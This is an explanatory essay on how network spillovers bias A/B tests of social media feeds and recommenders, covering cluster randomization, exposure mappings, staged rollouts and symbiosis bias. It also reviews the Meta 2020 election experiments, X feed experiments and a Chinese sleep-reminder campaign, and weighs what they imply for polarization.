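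Now suppose the company gives the new feed to a random half of its users. In a large network, about half of each user's friends have it, whichever feed that user has. Anger rises by 1 point on average across all users, so friends' influence adds half a point to everyone's anger. Users with the new feed end up 1.5 points angrier and the others 0.5 points angrier. The difference is 1 point, which equals τ, but the true effect of a launch is 2 points. If only 10% of users get the new feed, the increases are 1.1 and 0.1 points, and the difference is still 1.

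Trencséni derives a similar result for a model in which people respond to the total of what their friends post instead of the average, and simulates it on networks of up to a billion users. Running the test for longer doesn't help, because the direct effect appears in the first round and later rounds raise both groups about equally. The measured difference stays near 1, while the effect of a launch would climb from 1 to 2. If β were 0.9, the test would measure only a tenth of the launch effect. When people respond to the total, a few users with very many friends can amplify the launch effect further, and the test then underestimates it by more than the average number of friends would suggest.

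### Assigning clusters instead of people

*Graph cluster randomization* (2013) set out the standard remedy. Researchers first divide the network into clusters with many ties inside them and few between them. In one method, they pick a person at random, rule out everyone within two steps of that person, and repeat with those who remain until nobody is left. Each person they didn't pick then joins the cluster of the nearest person they did. Next, the researchers toss a coin for each cluster to decide which feed all its members get. Finally, they compare the two groups' averages, treating clusters rather than people as the independent units when they calculate the uncertainty.

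Let q be the share of a person's ties that stay inside the cluster, and let D be the measured difference between the two groups. Friends in other clusters are equally likely to have the new feed whichever group the person is in, so their influence cancels out. Friends in the same cluster always share the person's version, so on average their anger also differs by D between the groups. Therefore D = τ + βqD, which gives:

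D = τ/(1 − βq)

With q at 0.8, the test measures 1.67 of the true 2 points. But real networks are hard to divide this cleanly. Saint-Jacques and colleagues found that dividing LinkedIn into 10,000 equal-sized clusters kept only about 20% of people's connections within their own cluster. On Kuaishou, 44.7% of video shares stayed within the clusters described in *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*. The table shows what the model would give at these values with τ = 1 and β = 0.5.

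| Share of ties inside clusters | Measured effect (true effect 2) |
|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary A/B test) | 1.00 |
| 20% (as on LinkedIn) | 1.11 |
| 45% (as on Kuaishou) | 1.29 |
| 80% | 1.67 |
| 100% | 2.00 |

Clustering can reduce the bias even if people differ in how strongly they influence one another. Eckles, Karrer and Ugander (2017) prove this in *Design and Analysis of Experiments in Networks*, assuming that the effects of treating different people add up and that treating one person never lowers anyone's outcome. Let Bᵢⱼ be the effect on person i of treating person j. The global treatment effect is the sum of all the Bᵢⱼ divided by the number of people. An ordinary test captures only each person's effect on themselves, Bᵢᵢ, while a cluster test also captures the effects between members of the same cluster. Chance aside, any way of forming clusters therefore gives an estimate at least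 as close to the truth as an ordinary test does, and any harm an auditor measures this way is a lower bound on the total harm.

The second assumption could fail if an assistant cheered up its users but left their friends lonelier because they saw less of each other. If every spillover is negative, clustering still reduces the bias, but the estimated benefit is too high instead of too low. If some spillovers are positive and others negative, clustering can make the bias worse, because it may capture spillovers that previously offset the ones it misses. Saint-Jacques and colleagues warn that an ordinary test can get the sign of the effect wrong, for example when a feature makes its users less active but leads them to share more, which makes other people more active.

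The formula for D requires more assumptions than the theorem. It assumes that everyone has a similar number of friends and responds to them equally, that the recorded ties are the ones that carry influence, and that the new feed doesn't change who is connected to whom. The last assumption is doubtful for a feed, because X's algorithm led users to follow new accounts. In Trencséni's simulations of a feature that adds friends, randomizing by cluster preserved most of the effect only if the new friends belonged to the same cluster, and it lost its advantage when they were random users.

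The effect of friends may also not be proportional, because some people may take up a habit only once enough of their friends have it. Trencséni shows that below a critical share of treated users, such a habit stalls and an ordinary test measures nearly the whole effect. Above that share, the habit spreads to everyone, including the control group, and the difference between the groups almost vanishes. A difference that shrinks as a company treats more of its users is therefore a warning sign that the habit is spreading to the control group.

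### The price in precision

Randomly assigning two countries to different feeds would keep nearly every tie inside a cluster, but with only one country per feed, any other difference between the countries would look like an effect of the feed. Smaller clusters reduce this problem, but more ties then cross between clusters. Members of a cluster also tend to resemble one another, so a thousand people in one cluster provide much less information about the effect than a thousand people assigned separately.

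In the running example, an ordinary test is wrong by 1 point however many users it has. A cluster test with q at 0.8 is wrong by 0.33 points plus chance error. If the cluster test's standard error is 0.5 points, its typical error is √(0.33² + 0.5²), or about 0.6 points, which is clearly better than the ordinary test. If its standard error exceeds about 0.94 points, the ordinary test is typically closer to the truth.

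In simulations by Eckles and colleagues on networks of 1,000 people, randomizing whole clusters removed 58% to 99% of the bias when people's friends tended to know each other and both the direct effect and the influence of friends were present. In one such case, with fairly strong influence, it cut the typical error by about 40%. When influence was weak or friendships were scattered at random, the extra noise sometimes left the total error unchanged or increased it. Trencséni found that large clusters also increased the error on networks with a few very well-connected users.

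Companies disagree about whether clusters should be the same size. Kuaishou limits them to 250,000 users because very large clusters make the results unstable. *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes Facebook's system and reports that unequal clusters often capture more of the influence between users with no loss of precision, as long as the analysis adjusts for pre-test differences between clusters.

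Adjusting for earlier behaviour can make the estimates much more precise. After 28 days of a Kuaishou experiment, the unadjusted estimate of the effect on seven-day user retention was 0.169%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.317% to 0.655%. Using earlier behaviour to predict each group's retention, and analysing only the difference between actual and predicted retention, narrowed the interval to between 0.001% and 0.244%. This removed 94% of the estimate's variance, though the interval only barely excluded zero. Adjustment works less well for outcomes that the company didn't measure beforehand, which will often include beliefs and moods.

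### Running both tests on one platform

Kuaishou compared the two designs in parallel experiments on a 2% sample of users. To encourage people to share videos, it changed its video ranking and rearranged the friends' icons in its sharing panel. One experiment assigned users to these changes individually, and the other assigned whole clusters, which Kuaishou had formed by dividing about 370 million users into 73,340 groups averaging 5,045 members. The table shows the increase in each treated group relative to its control group.

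| | Users assigned individually | Clusters assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shares | 7.8% | 26.6% |
| Users who shared at least once | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| Users who sent a message | 1.9% | 5.0% |
| Seven-day retention | 0.05% | 0.13% |

The estimated effect on shares is 3.4 times as large when clusters are randomized as when individual users are. Kuaishou's researchers attribute the difference to spillovers, since people who receive a video often send one back. The paper is inconsistent about whether the user-level effect on retention was statistically significant, but the effects on sharing were significant in both experiments.

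The researchers also report that clustering kept 90% of shares within the same experimental group, compared with 50% under individual assignment. The 90% figure makes the clusters look tighter than they are because it counts only shares between people in the experiment and leaves out shares to the rest of the platform. The better value for the model's q is 0.447, since 44.7% of all shares stayed within a cluster. But at that value, a ratio of 3.4 would require a β of about 1.6, and any β above 1 means that sharing would grow without limit.

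The model must be incomplete. People probably return videos mainly to close friends, who are especially likely to be in their cluster, so the relevant share of ties may be well above 45%. If it were 90%, β would be 0.79 and a full launch would raise sharing by about 36%. Some users may also start sharing only after several friends do. Part of the gap could also be chance, which we can't rule out because the researchers give no confidence intervals for these figures. The comparison is still good evidence that an ordinary test can miss most of an effect on sharing. But multiplying other user-level estimates by 3.4 would be a mistake, particularly for moods or beliefs, because sharing a video always involves a second person.

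Facebook's system runs both designs by default, which Karrer and colleagues call a mixed experiment. It randomly divides the clusters into two pools, then assigns whole clusters in one pool and individual users in the other. If users don't affect each other, those with the new version should have the same average outcome in both pools. A gap shows interference, but the absence of a gap is less informative because the cluster estimate may be too noisy to reveal one. Karrer and colleagues say that earlier published experiments generally offered weak evidence of interference, perhaps because they were too imprecise. They found substantial interference in a number of the many experiments they ran at Facebook, and they describe two in detail.

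An auditor with both results can try to estimate the effect of a full launch. In the running example, individual assignment gives 1 and clusters with q at 0.8 give 1.67. The formula then gives β = (1 − 1/1.67)/0.8 = 0.5, so the launch effect is 2. Kuaishou's researchers suggest drawing a straight line through the results and extending it to the point where all sharing stays within groups. This worked in their simulations, in which people responded to their friends' versions but not to changes in their friends' behaviour. With contagion, the true relationship curves upwards, so a straight line through 1 and 1.67 would give only 1.83 instead of 2.

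Facebook can improve precision by restricting the analysis to users who encountered the feature under test, on the assumption that the test had no effect on anyone else. Karrer and colleagues include checks of this assumption. But the method is risky in an audit, because an auditor looking for harm to people who never use an assistant would exclude those people from the analysis.

### Comparing people whose friends have the same version

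Researchers can also reduce bias when they analyze the results, by comparing only people whose surroundings resemble a world where everyone has the new feed or one where no one does. They select these people with an exposure mapping, a rule that might count a person as fully exposed if they and at least three-quarters of their friends have the new feed, and as unexposed if they and at least three-quarters of their friends have the old one. The analysis leaves out everyone else.

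People with many friends are seldom fully exposed or fully unexposed to the new feed, so a simple comparison of those two groups gives them too little weight. Full exposure here means that a person and all of their friends have the new feed. Suppose that half the population has one friend and the other half has three, and that full exposure makes people with one friend 2 points angrier and people with three friends 6 points angrier. The true average effect is then 4 points. If a coin flip decides each person's feed, someone with one friend has a 1 in 4 chance of full exposure, and someone with three friends has a 1 in 16 chance. The fully exposed group will therefore contain about four people with one friend for each person with three, and its average effect will be about (4 × 2 + 6)/5 = 2.8 points.

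Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by weighting each person by 1 divided by their chance of ending up in that category. Each person with one friend counts 4 times and each person with three friends counts 16 times, which gives 4. The weights can become very large under individual assignment. Someone with ten friends has a 1 in 2,048 chance of full exposure, so a handful of such people could dominate the result. If the same eleven people belong to two clusters, the chance is 1 in 4. Cluster assignment therefore makes the analysis much more precise.

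Weighting can't help if some combination of a person's assignment and their friends' assignments never occurs. If a person and all their friends are in the same cluster, for instance, the person never has the old feed while the friends have the new one, so the experiment can't separate direct effects on that person from spillovers. Eckles and colleagues suggest reversing the assignment of a few randomly chosen people in each cluster. The Nigerian trial in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* used this method. The researchers assigned 4,253 clusters of X users, then switched each participant's own assignment with a probability of 18%. Among participants not assigned to the celebrity videos, those with many treated contacts posted no less hate than those with few (p = 0.77). But the accounts that participants reposted changed by about 78% from one month to the next,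 so the recorded network may have been a poor guide to who was influencing whom.

A more basic difficulty is that contagion itself violates most exposure mappings. If people respond to their friends' behaviour, and those friends respond to their own friends, after a few rounds an outcome depends on the treatment of people several steps away. In the running example, if a company assigns feeds individually and an analyst compares people whose friends all have the new feed with people whose friends all have the old one, ignoring friends of friends, the analyst would find τ + βτ, or 1.5, which is better than 1 but short of 2. In the simulations by Eckles and colleagues, improving the assignment usually helped more than improving the analysis. Counting only people with matching friends did reduce the bias, but under individual assignment it left so few people to compare that the typical error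 rose by almost 400% in some cases.

Researchers disagree about how much a wrong mapping matters. *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference* (Xu and Forastiere, 2026) discusses Sävje's argument that a mapping only has to define an interesting comparison, such as between people with many treated friends and people with few. The estimate can then be a valid average difference between these groups even if other things also affect the outcome. Xu and Forastiere want to know the true extent of the interference, so they treat a mismatch between the mapping and the actual interference as a source of bias. An auditor who needs the effect on a whole population should do the same, because an accurate estimate of immediate friends' influence can still be a poor estimate of the global effect.

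LinkedIn's clusters are each built around one person and also leave out friends of friends. An experiment using them would also give an estimate of 1.5 if the person at the centre got the same version as their connections. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) reports that a second version of LinkedIn's method increased the sample size fivefold.

Both kinds of cluster depend on a good record of who influences whom. LinkedIn found that a record of whose posts each user had seen in the past 90 days predicted current interactions well, and used it instead of the list of connections in tests of its feed. Records are especially likely to be incomplete for newer users, who may not yet have added the people they know. In *Learning to Bound Spill-over Effect under Structural Uncertainty*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2026) propose calculating a range of possible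 spillover effects for such users. Their method generates plausible versions of each user's missing ties by learning from users whose records seem complete. But it assumes that those users are correctly identified, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge nobody can test.

### Varying the share treated in each group

Schools, villages and workplaces are often more separate from one another than clusters on a social network are. If people affect only others in their own group, which is called partial interference, researchers can randomize in two stages. They first randomly assign each group a share of members to treat, then randomly choose which members to treat. The table shows the results that the running example would produce in large, closed groups.

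| Share of the group with the new feed | Average change without it | Average change with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | – |
| 25% | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 100% | – | 2.00 |

The direct effect is the difference between the two columns in any row, which is 1 point. The spillover effect is the difference between people who have the old feed in different rows, which is 0.75 points when three-quarters of the group have the new one. The global treatment effect is the difference between groups at 100% and groups at 0%. A sudden jump from one row to the next would suggest that the behaviour takes hold only above some threshold. The researchers don't need to know who is friends with whom inside each group.

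Dividing the groups among five treatment shares leaves fewer groups at 0% and 100%, which makes the estimate of the global effect less precise. If influence spreads between groups, some of it will also reach the groups at 0%, and the estimates will usually be too low. That risk was probably modest in the Honduran trial of maternal and child health education, which varied the share of households treated in each village. It would be greater for teenagers at neighbouring schools who follow each other online.

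The same kind of trial can show which people have the most effect on others. In *Design-Based Weighted Regression Estimators for Average and Conditional Spillover Effects*, Fang and Forastiere (2025) estimate how treating one person affects the outcomes of others in the group, and how that effect varies with the treated person's characteristics. They apply their method to an experiment in rural China in which some farmers attended intensive information sessions about weather insurance. An auditor could use the method to test whether heavy users of an assistant affect their classmates more than light users do.

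### Rolling a change out in stages

A company that doesn't know who influences whom can still estimate the global effect by treating different shares of its users at different times. In the running example, the average change across the platform is 0.2 points when 10% of users have the new feed and 1.8 points when 90% do. Dividing the 1.6-point increase by the change in share, 0.8, gives an estimated global effect of 2 points. The calculation uses only the average for all users, so it doesn't require data on who influenced whom.

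Other changes between the two measurements can distort the staged estimate. If an election makes everyone 0.4 points angrier in that time, the estimate rises from 2 to 2.5. With a smaller rollout, from nobody to 10% of users, the same election would raise it from 2 to 6. An ordinary A/B test avoids this problem because the election affects both groups equally. In Trencséni's simulations, a small drift could make the staged estimate far less accurate.

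Trencséni also tests an alternative that needs only one time period but requires a map of the network. It uses the random assignment to estimate τ and the strength of influence between friends, then calculates the effect of a full launch from those two estimates. This method still works when there is drift but does badly if the map is wrong. Its estimates were far off when a fifth of the recorded friendships carried no influence and an equal number of real ones were missing. An auditor could use both methods and check whether their results agree, since their main weaknesses are different.

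Staged rollouts also assume that outcomes settle before each measurement and rise linearly with the share of people treated. Anger may settle in weeks, but a belief that passes slowly between friends might take much longer. Switchback experiments, which repeatedly turn a feature on and off for everyone, depend even more on outcomes settling quickly. A harm that persists after the feature is switched off will carry into the next "off" period and make the effect look smaller.

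### Interference through a shared algorithm

Even if an auditor could divide users into groups with no ties between them, the groups might still affect each other through the recommender. Platforms commonly train their recommenders on what users click and watch. If the new and old versions both learn from everyone's behaviour, each version's recommendations depend partly on how users responded to the other. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan et al., 2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias and finds evidence of it in a large test on a global recommender system.

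Suppose the new version promotes hostile posts, and its users click on them. The old version trains on those clicks too, and starts to show hostile posts to the control group. The control group's feed is then more hostile than it would have been without the new version, so the difference between the groups understates the harm. The bias can also go the other way. A version that only recommends posts already known to be popular may look good because the other version tests new posts and produces the data on which ones people like.

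The earlier model shows why clusters don't solve this. If the indirect effect depends on the average among all the users whose data train the recommender, instead of the average among a person's friends, and β is still 0.5, then everyone receives the same indirect effect. An average Kuaishou cluster would supply about 0.001% of the training data, so q is practically zero. The test would estimate an effect of 1 instead of 2, whether the company randomizes individual users or clusters.

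The company can instead train each version only on data from its own group. In the model, this recovers the full 2 points because each group's behaviour affects only its own recommendations. In practice, a version tested on 1% of users would learn from only 1% of the data, so it might make worse recommendations than it would after a launch. Brennan and colleagues found in simulations that each design they examined reduced the bias somewhat but created new problems such as this one.

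A ranking algorithm can also spread effects between strangers without being retrained, as X's may have done in the Nigerian trial. The researchers looked for signs that treated users had broken chains of reposts, and found none. They could not observe the ranking directly, but if it was responsible, a map of who reposts whom would not have shown how the effects spread.

An auditor therefore needs to know who was assigned to each version of a system and what data that version learned from during the test. The same applies to an AI assistant if the company trains its next model on conversations from both groups. Freezing both versions until the test ends would keep the groups separate, but the test would miss any harm that arises because the system learns from the people it has changed.

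## What feed experiments on Facebook and X say about society

Companies can assign whole clusters of connected people to a new feed, but the best-known public studies of how feeds affect politics gave new feeds to individuals, whose friends mostly kept their existing ones. Most of these studies found little or no effect on political attitudes. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) cites the first results against the claim that the company's algorithms keep people divided. Critics reply that experiments on individuals were unlikely to detect an effect on a whole society.

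### Three changes to the Facebook feed

Meta ran the experiments with 17 academics during the 2020 US presidential election. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that 14.6 million Facebook users saw an invitation to take part and 193,880 (1.3%) agreed. For three months from late September, each experiment changed some participants' feeds and left the others' alone. Surveys measured, among other things, affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one) and issue polarization (how far the two parties' supporters disagree about policy).

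One experiment replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. Participants spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram and moved some of that time to TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, 48.1% of posts came from politically like-minded sources, compared with 53.7% in the usual feed, and 18.7% came from sources on the other side, compared with 20.7%. Participants saw almost half as many uncivil posts but over two-thirds more from untrustworthy sources. Neither kind of polarization changed significantly, nor did political knowledge or turnout.

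Another experiment removed every post that a friend, group or page had reshared. Participants saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and more content from politically moderate sources (26.2% of the feed instead of 22.6%). Polarization again did not change significantly, but participants seemed to know less about recent news.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on 23,377 users that cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight attitude measures. Most of the replacement posts came from sources that leaned neither way, so participants didn't see many more posts from the opposing side. According to Meta, participants were also more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw.

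There can be a real effect even when a result isn't statistically significant, so it is more useful to know how large an effect the data rule out. According to Cunningham, in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, the three experiments show that changing the feed alters affective polarization by less than 0.03 standard deviations. A shift of 0.03 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st.

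Participants had little chance to affect one another. About 231 million American adults used Facebook each month, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, so fewer than one in a thousand took part. If participants were scattered at random, someone with 300 friends had roughly a one in five chance of having a friend in the study. The experiments therefore give sound estimates only of what happens when one person's feed changes and everyone else's stays the same.

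Even for the participants themselves, switching to a chronological feed did not fully remove the algorithm's influence. Friends who still had the algorithmic feed shared posts they found there, and those posts then appeared in participants' chronological feeds.

### Paying people to leave

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, tested a more drastic change by paying people to deactivate their accounts. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. A random 27% received $150 to deactivate for the six weeks before the election, and the rest received $25 to do so for one week. Comparing the groups therefore shows the effect of five extra weeks away. During those five weeks, the first group was about 83% less likely than the second to use the platform on a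 given day.

The table shows the effect of staying away completely, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper's text states them.

| | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.031 (−0.062 to 0.000) | −0.030 (−0.064 to 0.003) |
| Issue polarization | Between −0.04 and 0.04 | Between −0.04 and 0.04 |
| Political knowledge | −0.033 (−0.069 to 0.003) | Between −0.028 and 0.050 |
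| Political participation | −0.167 | −0.090 |

Only the falls in participation were significant after Allcott and colleagues adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested, and those falls came mainly from people posting less about politics and signing fewer petitions online. Any effect on turnout was probably no larger than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction. People who left Facebook knew less about recent news but may have become slightly better at recognizing false stories, and these two changes partly cancel out in the overall result for knowledge. Leaving Facebook may also have reduced support for Trump, by the equivalent of 1.3% of his voters switching to Biden, but this result narrowly missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

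The estimated effects on affective polarization are small but, if real, not negligible. Allcott and colleagues cite research showing that affective polarization in the US has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. A fall of 0.031 in five weeks would undo about a year and a half of that growth. An earlier deactivation experiment, before the 2018 midterm elections, found a significant fall of 0.10 in issue polarization. The 2020 confidence intervals are hard to reconcile with an effect that large, though people may have seen so much politics elsewhere during the presidential campaign that leaving one platform made less difference.

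The participants' friends stayed on the platforms and could still reach them through Messenger and WhatsApp. Allcott and colleagues warn that removing many users at once, or abolishing a platform, could also change how people get information and what the news media cover. Their experiment couldn't measure either change.

Political advertisements also seem to have mattered little. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed them from some users' feeds for the last six weeks of the campaign. They found no detectable effects in an experiment with 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram.

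### Emergency changes during the study

The chronological-feed experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, and the algorithm it used as a comparison changed partway through. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking around the election, meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using a separate dataset from Meta, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% from 3 November.

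Guess and colleagues, who ran that experiment, had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the chronological feed's level is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's level is 59. Without a 24% cut it would have been 78 (59/0.76), and the gap would have been 22% instead of 41%. The true correction is probably smaller, because the first 40 days of the experiment came before the drop. The two studies also used different measures. Bagchi and colleagues classified outlets by their ratings for factual reporting, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from anyone with two or more reports against them.

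*Science* published a response from Guess and colleagues alongside the letter (Beckwith, 2024, *Science publishes eLetter on 2023 study by Guess et al*). The original paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but readers couldn't learn from that caveat that the algorithm being studied changed during the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues note that Guess and colleagues had registered their plans in advance, whereas platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, so a company that knows it is under study could temporarily improve its feed.

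The dispute weakens the claim that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation, but it has less bearing on the attitude results. If the comparison feed had less untrustworthy news than usual, the algorithm would look less harmful than it normally is, though nobody knows by how much. The objection mostly doesn't apply to the deactivation study, because its participants were away from 30 September to 3 November and the drop in untrustworthy news began only at the end of that period.

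The emergency changes also make a more recent result from the same project harder to interpret. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) removed posts by repeat spreaders of misinformation from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 users for three months. Exposure to those sources fell by about 70%, but none of ten outcomes on either platform changed measurably. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu notes that this removed about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, from a feed that Meta had already cleaned up. Nearly 80% of the untrustworthy content went to 23% of accounts. The heaviest consumers showed no measurable change either, but the estimates for them are less precise.

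### Turning X's algorithm on and off

All of the Meta experiments took something away from people who had used it for years. In a seven-week experiment on X in 2023, Gauthier and colleagues also tested what happens when people start using the algorithmic feed. They randomly assigned participants to the algorithmic or chronological feed, so some switched the algorithm on, others switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they had. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment and 1,206 the chronological one. The researchers worked without X's cooperation. They paid participants to keep to the assigned setting, and about 85% said they had mostly or always done so.

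The table shows effects in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals for the results the researchers describe in detail. Positive numbers in the first four rows mean more conservative views.

| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| All views on policy and current news | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04 |
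| Investigations of Trump unacceptable | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Engagement with X | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |

The missing reversal isn't due to a small sample, because three times as many people were in the group that could switch the algorithm off. The p-value for the first row implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If switching off had undone the effect of switching on, the estimate would have been about −0.12, which is outside that interval.

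Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the accounts people follow explain the difference. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservatives and political activists and far fewer from news outlets, and people who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. The share of posts from conservative accounts was then 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) even in their chronological feeds than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched it on. Someone who later turned the algorithm off would keep seeing posts from the accounts they had followed.

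New follows could plausibly make an effect persist, but they probably can't explain the whole shift in opinion. The share of people who followed any conservative account rose by only 3.7 percentage points. If the shift of 0.12 standard deviations had come entirely from those people, they would have moved by more than three standard deviations on average. People who already followed such accounts may have added more of them, and posts in the algorithmic feed may have persuaded people directly.

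The evidence for hysteresis comes from comparing two different groups, since nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. One group had chosen to leave X's default feed and was slightly older, more educated and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but they acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could make people both choose the chronological feed and respond differently to the algorithm. A trial that switched the algorithm on and then off for the same people could distinguish hysteresis from the effect of such a trait.

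X's algorithm didn't measurably change affective polarization, but *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), an earlier version of the paper by Piccardi and colleagues, found that moving hostile posts up or down in the feed did. Participants opened X about as often as before, so the effect probably came from the posts themselves. Switching to a chronological feed changes many kinds of content and the time people spend on the platform at the same time, and some of those changes may offset each other.

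### A recommender that learned from a sleep reminder

A feed may also respond to an experiment. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a week-long campaign in 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos urging viewers to go to bed. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m., until one of them appeared in the user's feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 of the others.

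The campaign made people stay up later. Use between 1 and 5 a.m. rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Eight weeks after the platform stopped promoting the videos, night-time use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The campaign provided that data, and afterwards the recommender showed these users more videos about games, anime and sport, and fewer about cars and farming. The categories that gained most tended to be those that celebrity fans had already been seeing. Viewing of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change didn't cover, stayed the same.

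The rise in use is well supported, but the evidence for its explanation is weaker. Only 18.5% of treated users received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. If the reminder caused the entire increase, a single video of under thirty seconds raised night-time use by 93% among the people who saw it because of the campaign, which is a large effect for one extra piece of information. The researchers also expected the recommender to learn most about users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups aren't statistically significant. A stronger test would stop the recommender from learning for a random half of the treated users.

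Luo and colleagues regard their estimates as lower bounds, because training the recommender on data from both groups may have changed the control group's feeds in the same direction as the treatment group's (symbiosis bias). They expect this bias to be modest, since only a tenth of users were in the treatment group. A campaign aimed at everyone would train the recommender on ten times as many responses, so its effect could differ from the trial's even if users never communicated with each other.

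### From 0.03 standard deviations to a national trend

Affective polarization in the US has risen by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, according to Cunningham, a former economist and data scientist at Facebook and Twitter. An effect below 0.03 standard deviations seems trivial in comparison, but Cunningham argues that social media's total effect could be 10 or 20 times larger than these experiments would measure, and gives six reasons why the two might differ.

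First, Cunningham calculates that the experiments reduced exposure to political content on Facebook by only about 15%. If the effect is proportional to the reduction, removing all political content would have 6.7 times the effect, or up to 0.2 standard deviations.

The deactivation study, published after the three experiments Cunningham discusses, can be used to check this. Its participants gave up almost all of Facebook, but the interval for affective polarization extends only to 0.062. Going from a partial change to a nearly complete one therefore seems to multiply the upper bound by about two, not seven. The comparison is inexact because people who left Facebook spent some of that time on other apps and also lost friendly, non-political posts that might have reduced polarization.

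The second reason is breadth, since the experiments miss whatever people pass on to their friends and family.

Third, the experiments were short. Cunningham counts 1.5 months of exposure, roughly the time from their start to the election, whereas many Americans had used Facebook for over a decade. But an effect at the ceiling of 0.03 standard deviations per 1.5 months can't keep adding up at that rate, because ten years would produce 2.4 standard deviations, more than twice the entire rise since before Facebook existed. Either the true effect is well below the ceiling, or much of it fades or levels off.

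The fourth is timing. Facebook had already sharply reduced partisan content before the experiments began, so an earlier version of the feed may have caused more harm.

Cunningham's summary also lists category and population without explaining them. Category probably refers to Facebook being only one kind of social media, and population to the possibility that the volunteers respond differently from other people. Accounting for the first would usually raise the total, but accounting for the second could raise or lower it. For example, participants in the deactivation study were more liberal and more engaged with civic content than typical users, though the researchers weighted the results to compensate.

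Multiplying 0.03 by 10 or 20 gives 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, which is between 27% and 55% of the long-term rise. Explaining the whole rise would take a multiplier of about 37. Cunningham says the experiments are consistent even with that, which is true because they can't set a firm limit on the multiplier. But 0.03 is the largest effect the data allow, not the best estimate. If the true figure is 0.01, the same multipliers give only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations.

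Cunningham doubts that social media caused most of the rise in polarization, for reasons that don't depend on the experiments. It had been growing for 20 years before social media appeared, and much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access. Cable television and talk radio also spread a lot of partisan argument. Other countries that use the same platforms haven't seen a similar increase.

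The growth in polarization among people without internet access is strong evidence against an effect limited to social media users, but weaker evidence against one that spreads, because someone who has never been online may hear about the latest outrage from a relative or from a television host who found it on X. However, even an effect that spreads can't explain the growth that came before social media, and it would be odd for it to polarize Americans but leave people elsewhere unaffected.

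### Why the effect on society may differ

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that experiments on individuals will usually underestimate what social media does to society. They give four reasons: the experiments measure individuals when the concern is collective, they remove a cause whose effects may remain after it is gone, they end before feedback effects have fully developed, and they leave out how people influence one another.

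Some outcomes are properties of a whole network, such as how far a country's left and right follow separate news sources, so no change to one person's feed can reveal them. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) explored this example in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, using a simulation based on Italian Twitter users' retweets of politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. Giving every simulated user a chronological feed made the audiences of different outlets and politicians overlap more in every run. With only 10% of users on that feed, the overlap increased in 86% of runs.

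The simulation shows how a collective outcome could change while individual attitudes stay the same, but much of the result follows from its assumptions. Pisani and colleagues defined the chronological feed as one that shows people only the accounts they retweeted the month before, in proportion to how often those accounts post. This removes the influence of similar users, which was pulling people towards the same sources as their peers. The simulated users can't discover new accounts, and politicians don't change what they post when the feed changes. The model also doesn't address whether people would become less hostile.

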